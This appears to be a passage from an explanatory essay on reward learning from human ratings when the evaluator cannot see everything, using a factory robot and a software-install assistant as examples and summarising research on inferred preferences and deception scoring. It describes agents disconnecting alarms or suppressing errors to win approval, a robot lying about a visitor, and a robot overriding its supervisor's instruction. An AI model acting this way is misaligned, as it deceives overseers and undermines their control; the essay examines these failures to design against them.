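The alarm example needs only two features to begin with: whether the machine works and whether the robot used parts. When the robot disconnects the alarm, the supervisor believes that the machine works and that no parts were used. She rates this 10, so a working machine must be worth 10. When the robot repairs the machine, she believes that it works and that parts were used. She rates this 8, so using parts must be worth −2. Disconnecting the alarm actually left the machine broken and used no parts, so it was worth 0, and the program correctly prefers the repair, which was worth 8. If the program had assumed that she knew the alarm was disconnected, it would have concluded that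 she was happy with a broken machine as long as the alarm was silent.

Perhaps she does like the quiet, though. If quiet is a third feature, her two ratings can't show how much she values it, because both times she believed the machine was working *and* quiet. Her ratings fit a value of 10 for a working machine and 0 for quiet, or the reverse. With the reverse values, disconnecting the alarm is the best action. This ambiguity remains even if the program's model of her beliefs is exactly right.

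Lang and colleagues found the same problem in one of their software examples. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the user's ratings show only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely, her ratings are consistent with a value of 10 for each, but also with −90 for the installation without suppression and 110 for the one with it. An agent that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors whenever it could.

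In the alarm example, one more rating would help. If the supervisor sees for herself that a machine is broken but quiet, and rates this at 0, then quiet is worth nothing to her and her earlier ratings were for the repair. Lang and Forré represent each situation as a list of numbers, one for each feature. They prove that the ambiguity in an evaluator's ratings disappears if the true list for every possible situation is a weighted sum of the lists that describe what she believed when she rated. Before the extra rating, no such sum could produce "broken, no parts, quiet", because whenever the supervisor heard silence, she had believed the machine was working.

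The evaluator therefore doesn't have to be right every time. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer misses a security flaw in a piece of code, so her ratings are compatible with a reward for security flaws. If she notices the flaw in another piece of code she rates, the program can work out how much she dislikes flaws and apply this to the code where she missed one. But if nobody ever notices a certain kind of fault, the program can't learn from ratings alone that it is bad. The designers would have to supply that knowledge in some other way.

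### If the program is wrong about her

All this depends on attributing the right beliefs to the evaluator. Suppose the supervisor is only 80% sure that a quiet machine without a bill has been repaired, so she rates it 8 instead of 10. With the original two features, a program that thinks she is certain will infer that a working machine is worth 8 and that parts cost nothing. It will still prefer repairs to disconnected alarms, but it will waste parts. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error about the evaluator's beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred worth of each outcome, though how small depends on the problem.

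A large error about what the supervisor believes can reverse the agent's conclusion about what she wants. Suppose she knows that the machine is broken and is going to the scrapyard tomorrow. The alarm is giving her a headache, so she gives the robot 10 points for silencing it. A program that attributes her rating to a false belief that the machine works will order parts and repair the machine.

So far, the method has worked only in very small tests. Lang and colleagues gave a learner the exact beliefs of a simulated user in four versions of the software problem. It found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings were still ambiguous. Ambiguity also explains the failure.

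Nobody can write down all the features a real person cares about, let alone what she believes about each one. Lang and Forré show that a rougher model is enough, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activity of a large language model as the list of features. To estimate what the evaluator believes, designers could tell the same language model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They haven't tested this, and they warn that a language model can say what a mistaken person would say while still representing the truth internally.

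Their simplest suggestion is for cases where the evaluator misses something only because she can't see it. The program reads only what she saw while it is learning her values, and reads the full record later, when it judges the agent. In the form of RLHF that Lang and colleagues criticise, the program has the full record from the start, so it can learn to associate a disconnected alarm with a high rating.

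### Approval, outcomes or accurate beliefs

The supervisor's approval is therefore only one thing that designers could reward. They could instead reward the outcome, valued by the preferences they infer from her behaviour, or the accuracy of her beliefs. With the trusting supervisor, who just wants a working machine, the three compare as follows:

| What the robot does | Her approval | The outcome | Is she right about the machine? |
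|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the machine | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Disconnects the alarm | 10 | 0 | No |
| Leaves the alarm ringing | 0 | 0 | Yes |

**Approval** is the easiest reward to use, because nobody has to inspect the machine or guess what the supervisor believes. Companies can collect ratings for almost any task, which helps explain why RLHF is so common. Rewarding approval also gives an agent a reason to do as people ask. If the supervisor says to leave the machine alone, she will probably give a low rating to a robot that touches it.

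An agent rewarded for approval can gain by disconnecting alarms and hiding errors. If its evaluator is suspicious, it can also gain by giving unnecessary tours and reports. An agent can even win approval without understanding what anyone believes, as o3 did when it persuaded people by continually offering arguments.

Lang and Forré want an agent to pursue outcomes, and Marklund and Van Roy defend the same aim. Marklund and Van Roy's method of separating what people want from what they expect also worked in simulations where the expectations were wrong. However, it assumes that people know what happened in the part they are judging, so it would not detect the disconnected alarm by itself. Researchers have also pursued this aim through assistance games, which treat a person and a machine as two players on the same side. In 2024 Scott Emmons and colleagues extended these games to players who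 can't see everything.

Rewarding the outcome is the only option in the table that makes repairing the machine the single best choice. But it can lead the robot to override what the supervisor says. Suppose she tells it to leave the machine alone. The robot infers that she values a working machine, and that she said this only because the silence made her think nothing was wrong. Repairing the machine scores 8 and obeying her scores 0, so the robot repairs it. If the machine is going to the scrapyard and only she knew that, the robot was wrong to overrule her. Even if the robot is right about her mistake, she may mind being ignored, and the score won't reflect that unless the designers included it as a feature.

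An agent rewarded only for outcomes also gets no reward for honesty itself. If the supervisor tends to get in the way during repairs, the robot might get a higher reward by falsely telling her that she has a visitor at the front desk.

**Accurate beliefs** are what Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded. In their conversations, a speaker knows the true value of several features, such as the size of a house, and another language model estimates what the listener believes about each one. If *φ* lists the true values and *b* lists the listener's beliefs, the speaker's score for deception is

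(‖φ − b<sub>after</sub>‖ − ‖φ − b<sub>before</sub>‖) / n

Each pair of bars stands for the total error across all the features, and *n* is the number of things the speaker said. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception, and this score correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. The score also detects a speaker who misleads someone without saying anything false.

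Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score to train a small Llama model to sell houses less deceptively. Its deception score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version, a fall of 77.6%. Its task score was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though they describe this as no significant sacrifice. Another model, trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations, scored 0.52 on the task and 0.25 on deception. The listeners were also simulated, and they were told nothing that would make them suspicious, whereas real buyers may discount what a seller says.

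The alarm example shows the main weakness of rewarding the robot only for the accuracy of its supervisor's beliefs. The robot scores the same whether it repairs the machine or leaves the alarm ringing, because either way she knows what state the machine is in. If she wrongly believes that a second machine is broken, the robot can also score well by breaking it, which makes her belief true.

The robot may also correct her needlessly. If the list of features includes the colour of every bolt, it will earn points for interrupting her to correct mistakes about those colours. Abdulhai and colleagues largely avoid this by listing only a few features that matter to the listener. A designer could instead weight each feature by how much a mistake about it would change what she does, which is close to how the pasta planner decided that the cook didn't need to hear about the counter. Dividing by *n*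 causes a separate problem, because a speaker who misleads a buyer over ten remarks gets half the penalty of one who does the same damage in five.

Scoring an agent on accuracy requires someone to know the truth during training. This is easy for houses in a simulation, but in the factory someone would have to walk over and look at the machine. Scoring it on outcomes also requires knowing the truth, along with an estimate of what the supervisor values.

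Designers can combine the objectives. Suppose the robot earns the worth of the outcome but loses 3 points if its actions leave the supervisor with a false belief about whether the machine works. Repairing the machine then earns 8, leaving the alarm ringing earns 0, and disconnecting the alarm loses 3. If the designers extend the penalty to other false beliefs that affect what the supervisor does, it also discourages the lie about the visitor.

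No penalty of this kind determines what the robot should do when the supervisor says to leave the machine alone, but the robot can tell her that the machine is broken and ask again. If she now wants a repair, her first answer came from the false belief. If she says that the machine is going to the scrapyard, the robot has learned something that was missing from its model of her preferences. Asking again interrupts her, and it works only if she believes what the robot says about the machine.
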